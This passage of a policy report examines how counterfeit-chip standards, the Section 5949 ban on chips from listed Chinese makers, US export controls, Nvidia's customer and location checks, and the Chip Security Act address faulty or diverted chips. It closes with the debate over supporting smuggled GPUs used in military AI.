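| AS6496 | Authorised distributors | Traceability to the maker and control of returned goods |
| AS6171 | Test laboratories | Test methods, and how many of them a given level of risk requires |

AS6496 covers returned goods because counterfeits can enter the authorised channel through them. A customer can buy 100 genuine chips and return 100 fakes for a refund, and the distributor may then sell the fakes to another customer.

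Under AS6171, a laboratory grades risk based on the seller, the part and the equipment the part is for. A commercial memory chip may need only a few checks if it is for an office printer, but many more if it is for a missile. This directs expensive tests to the parts whose failure would matter most. The grading depends on honest information about the seller and the intended use, and the tests mainly check whether a part matches its label.

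No public study seems to have compared how often distributors that follow AS6081 sell counterfeits with how often other distributors do. The Missile Defense Agency inspected independent distributors before SAE published the standard in 2012. Repeating those inspections would show whether distributors' practices had improved, though not how many counterfeits they sold.

### The 2016 audit

GAO's undercover buyers received suspect parts in 2012. *Counterfeit Parts*, GAO's 2016 audit of whether the reporting system worked, counted 526 reports of suspect counterfeits that defence agencies and contractors submitted to GIDEP from 2011 to 2015, or about 105 a year. ERAI, which covers the whole electronics trade, recorded about 515 in 2025.

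Officials told GAO that reports rose because Congress was paying attention to counterfeits in 2011 and 2012, and that they later fell partly because contractors had become better at avoiding bad parts. But reports could also have fallen because Congress was paying less attention, even if the number of counterfeits stayed the same.

GAO found three weaknesses in the Defense Department's reporting. The department did not check whether its agencies reported as required, so the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the military's spare parts, may have reported too few cases. The department had no common rule on how much evidence an agency needed before reporting, and the logistics agency required far more than the Navy did. Agencies usually restricted their reports to government readers, so companies buying from the same sellers did not see the warnings.

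A high standard of evidence protects honest sellers from false accusations, but it delays warnings. Suppose an agency finds sanding marks on a batch of chips but waits three months for the manufacturer to confirm a forgery before reporting it. If the seller ships 1,000 chips a month, 3,000 more reach other buyers during the wait. GAO suggested tiered reporting, so that an agency could warn others early and state how far its assessment had progressed.

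GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as implemented. In December 2016, the agency that oversees defence contracts gave contractors a more detailed version of the checklist it uses to assess their systems. The other three recommendations were not implemented until August 2022, when the department issued an instruction that assigns responsibility for overseeing reports, refers agencies to criteria for deciding when a part is suspect, and explains when they may restrict access. As GAO describes it, the instruction gives general guidance on evidence but does not mention the suggested tiers.

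These changes address the right problems, but "implemented" here means that the department issued guidance. GAO's notes include no later count of reports, no measure of how quickly agencies file them and no estimate of how many counterfeits still get through. A direct test would be far more informative than a rise or fall in GIDEP reports. Investigators would offer contractors known counterfeits through ordinary brokers and record how many the contractors caught. If the contractors caught 45 out of 50, the true detection rate would probably lie between 78% and 97%.

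### Section 5949 and the maker's nationality

A newer rule, Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act, bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies and their affiliates: SMIC, which makes chips to other companies' designs; CXMT, which makes working memory; and YMTC, which makes flash storage. On 17 February 2026 the council that writes federal procurement rules proposed a regulation to apply the ban from 23 December 2027. The comment period closed on 20 April, and there was no sign of a final rule by early December 2026.

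The proposal has two parts, as the law blog Inside Government Contracts (2026) explains. Part A covers products that contain a listed company's chips, including ordinary commercial goods and purchases under $15,000, which procurement rules often exempt. Part B covers critical systems, such as weapons and intelligence networks, and also bans products that use equipment containing those chips. For example, an agency could not buy a ground station for a critical system if the station controls a drone that contains an SMIC chip, even if the station itself has none.

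Sellers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" and certify the result. Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls this a heavier duty than comparable rules impose, because a seller that can't trace its chips must make its own suppliers investigate and certify. The seller does not need an outside audit or a list of every component, and it may normally rely on its suppliers' certificates unless it has reason to doubt them. A contractor that later discovers or suspects a listed chip has 72 hours to report it, whereas the statute allows 60 days. Sellers that disclose such chips can avoid civil liability, though a company that built the product itself must also remove them.

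The ban has several exceptions. Agencies may keep equipment they acquired before the start date, so older equipment, for which authorised parts are often hardest to find, is mostly outside the ban. Agency heads can also grant two-year waivers, and commercial products with no alternative source get another year, until December 2028.

Whatever its value against espionage or dependence on China, Section 5949 is a poor filter for faulty chips. Each type of rule catches a different problem:

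| Chip | Counterfeit clauses | Section 5949 | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, sound CXMT memory chip with honest papers | Allowed | Banned | Not the target |
| Worn American-designed FPGA sold as new | Banned | Usually allowed | Depends on destination |
| New H100 smuggled to China | Not the target | Not the target | Banned |
| New GPU from an authorised seller that silently miscalculates | Allowed until someone notices | Usually allowed | Depends on destination |

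A ban on listed makers also depends on accurate markings. GAO's laboratory once found a competitor's silicon inside memory chips, and a seller could hide an SMIC or YMTC chip in the same way. Supplier certificates would not reveal the substitution, because the supplier might believe the label too. The counterfeit clauses and Section 5949 may therefore support each other. Companies that map their suppliers to comply with Section 5949 will also find gaps in the ownership records that the counterfeit rules require.

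Congress may extend the practice of selecting chips by origin. Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a House provision against buying certain military chips made in China from silicon carbide, a material common in power electronics.

### Export controls and customer checks

Export controls are meant to keep advanced accelerators away from certain users, chiefly in China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the agency considers likely routes for diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies with American headquarters are exempt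 if the transactions are reported.

The rule also covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, and data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). A chip's points depend on its speed and the precision of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than a twentieth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

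Nvidia has added its own checks, mainly on neoclouds, companies whose business is renting out GPUs. Faisal relays a report that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and each one's computing needs before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment on that report. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a reported demand that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A provider that met this demand could still earn almost half its revenue from Chinese customers.

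On 30 November, Nvidia announced that non-US neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for proving the identity and location of GPUs to American auditors, and that it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. This was a change from its earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China.

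Customer lists would probably stop a neocloud that openly serves Chinese clients. They are less effective against a scheme like the one alleged in the Super Micro case, because a company willing to pose as the final user and set up dummy servers could also invent customers. Fleet Intelligence works better because a dummy server has no GPU to identify, but it covers only a small part of the market so far. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about six times the 17,000 that may have been in the servers missing in that case.

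Stricter enforcement could reduce the number of diverted chips but raise the fault rate among those in use, because worn chips would make up a larger share. Suppose buyers in a restricted country obtain 800 new smuggled GPUs and 200 worn ones each month. If better enforcement halves the supply of new ones, the worn share rises from 20% to 33%, although the number of worn GPUs stays the same. If some buyers who can't get new chips then turn to used ones, that number rises too. Something similar happened when Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 and demand for used A100s and H100s surged.

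### Chips that prove where they are

Location checks can use the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server asks the chip for a signed answer, as in attestation, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so every millisecond of the round trip corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance:

greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

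If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from the chip over optical fibre after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds over fibre and about 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

Location checks time a chip's reply to a server. A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. Network congestion can also slow a reply, so a slow one doesn't prove that the chip is far away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that these checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which warehouse in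 a city holds it.

A missing response is harder to interpret. The chip may be in China, switched off, broken, or on a network that its owner has isolated for security. An operator could explain a few unresponsive chips but would struggle to explain the 17,000 in the Super Micro example. So the method could reveal that a large batch was missing without showing where it went.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The Senate bill, as introduced in 2025, required location verification on covered chips within 180 days (U.S. Congress). A June 2026 version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) allows a year and calls for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted. That term is much broader than location verification. In an earlier House version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman,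 2026), it includes periodic audits of the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department chooses which mechanisms to require.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a buyer can prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to prepare their dummy servers before a government inspection. If the department chose periodic audits alone, it would rely on the kind of check that this scheme allegedly defeated. A signed response from each GPU would have been much harder to fake.

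Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether such checks are practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's technical staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is better evidence of feasibility than either statement, at least for customers who cooperate, but it is less informative about owners who try to disable the software. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill, arguing that it would make export controls more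 effective and harder for China to evade.

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his support removed the last obstacle to adding the act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due within days. One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

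If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and becomes law in December, the requirement will start by the end of 2027. The House version applies to chips exported or transferred abroad under the new rule, so it would do little about the H100s already passing through Shenzhen's repair shops. A location check also doesn't reveal wear. It could help honest owners indirectly, because a manufacturer that knows where its chips are can warn the people who have chips from a bad batch.

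### The backdoor allegation

China's government sees tracking as a threat to its own users. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and to claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

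Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. In a blog post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any hidden control would be a weakness that hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. Reber distinguished hidden controls from software that owners choose to install, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

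The distinction is sound, but Nvidia has since made it more awkward for itself to rely on. When the company introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, it presented the software as a tool for customers to monitor their own machines. A neocloud that must now run the software can still see it, so it is not a backdoor, but running it is no longer voluntary. Verifying a chip's location does not by itself give anyone the power to stop the chip, but a Chinese regulator could reasonably ask what other functions Washington might require later.

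The allegation matters for reliability even if it is false. Owners who fear hidden controls may cut their GPUs off from the internet and refuse new firmware, including updates that fix errors. They may also struggle to tell sabotage from wear, because a chip designed to give occasional wrong answers would look much like one with an aged circuit. Repeating the work on a second chip of the same model would usually expose wear in one of them, but it could miss a planted error if both chips contained it.

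### The dispute over support

American export rules forbid anyone, including Nvidia, from servicing a product they know was exported illegally. This creates a dilemma when smuggled chips end up in military AI, because the lack of support burdens the owner but might also lead to errors that hurt other people.

Nobody prominent seems to have debated this in public, so both sides here are reconstructions. Nvidia came closest to the first side when it said that using restricted products without its support is a "nonstarter", but it was describing a practical obstacle, not defending a policy of making foreign weapons less reliable.

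One argument against supporting diverted chips is that export controls can't stop every shipment, so they should also make smuggled chips less reliable and less useful. An owner without warranties, diagnostics or replacements has to buy spares, hire specialists and accept lost time. If Nvidia supported diverted chips, smugglers could sell them at a higher price and more people would buy them.

Known repair prices suggest that this cost is modest. At Shenzhen's rates, one repair every two to five years costs between $280 and $1,400 a year, or about 1.5% to 8% of the price of a used H100. A skilled laboratory can also catch most known silent errors using about 1% of its computing time, as ByteDance does. Costs of this size are unlikely to deter buyers who already pay a premium for scarce hardware, although staffing and lost computing time would add to the total.

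On the other hand, denying support makes foreign military AI more dangerous to everyone. A faulty target detector may cause an attack on a civilian vehicle, and a faulty warning system may report an attack that isn't happening. The commanders of a drone force may not notice the few missions they lose to silent faults, so they would have little reason to spend money on finding the faults, while the people near a wrongly chosen target would bear the worst of the harm.

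This argument has weak points too. No public record connects an accident with a diverted chip, and many diverted chips are new, with no wear to repair. Support would also make the weapons more effective. Suppose, hypothetically, that repairing 100 faulty drones prevented five attacks on wrong targets and added eight successful attacks on intended ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on who the intended targets are, and a government at war with the drones' owner would not think so. Any real estimate would have to weigh both effects.

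Whether denying support would make the weapons safer also depends on how the military would respond. It would if unreliable hardware persuaded commanders to keep a person in control of each attack, but not if they used the chips anyway or replaced them with untested local ones. In most experiments on faulty hardware, the system usually still worked, which suggests that commanders would often have no obvious reason to become cautious.

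As a compromise, Nvidia could share information instead of offering repairs. It could publish reference answers for demanding calculations, known patterns of silent errors and advice on when to retire a GPU. Any owner could use these, including the many lawful owners of second-hand cards. They would help smugglers' customers a little, but the most capable of those customers, such as large Chinese laboratories, could already build similar tests. Smaller operators without specialist staff would benefit most. Export lawyers would still have to decide whether general publication differs from servicing a particular illegal chip, and Nvidia would have to reveal more about how its products fail.
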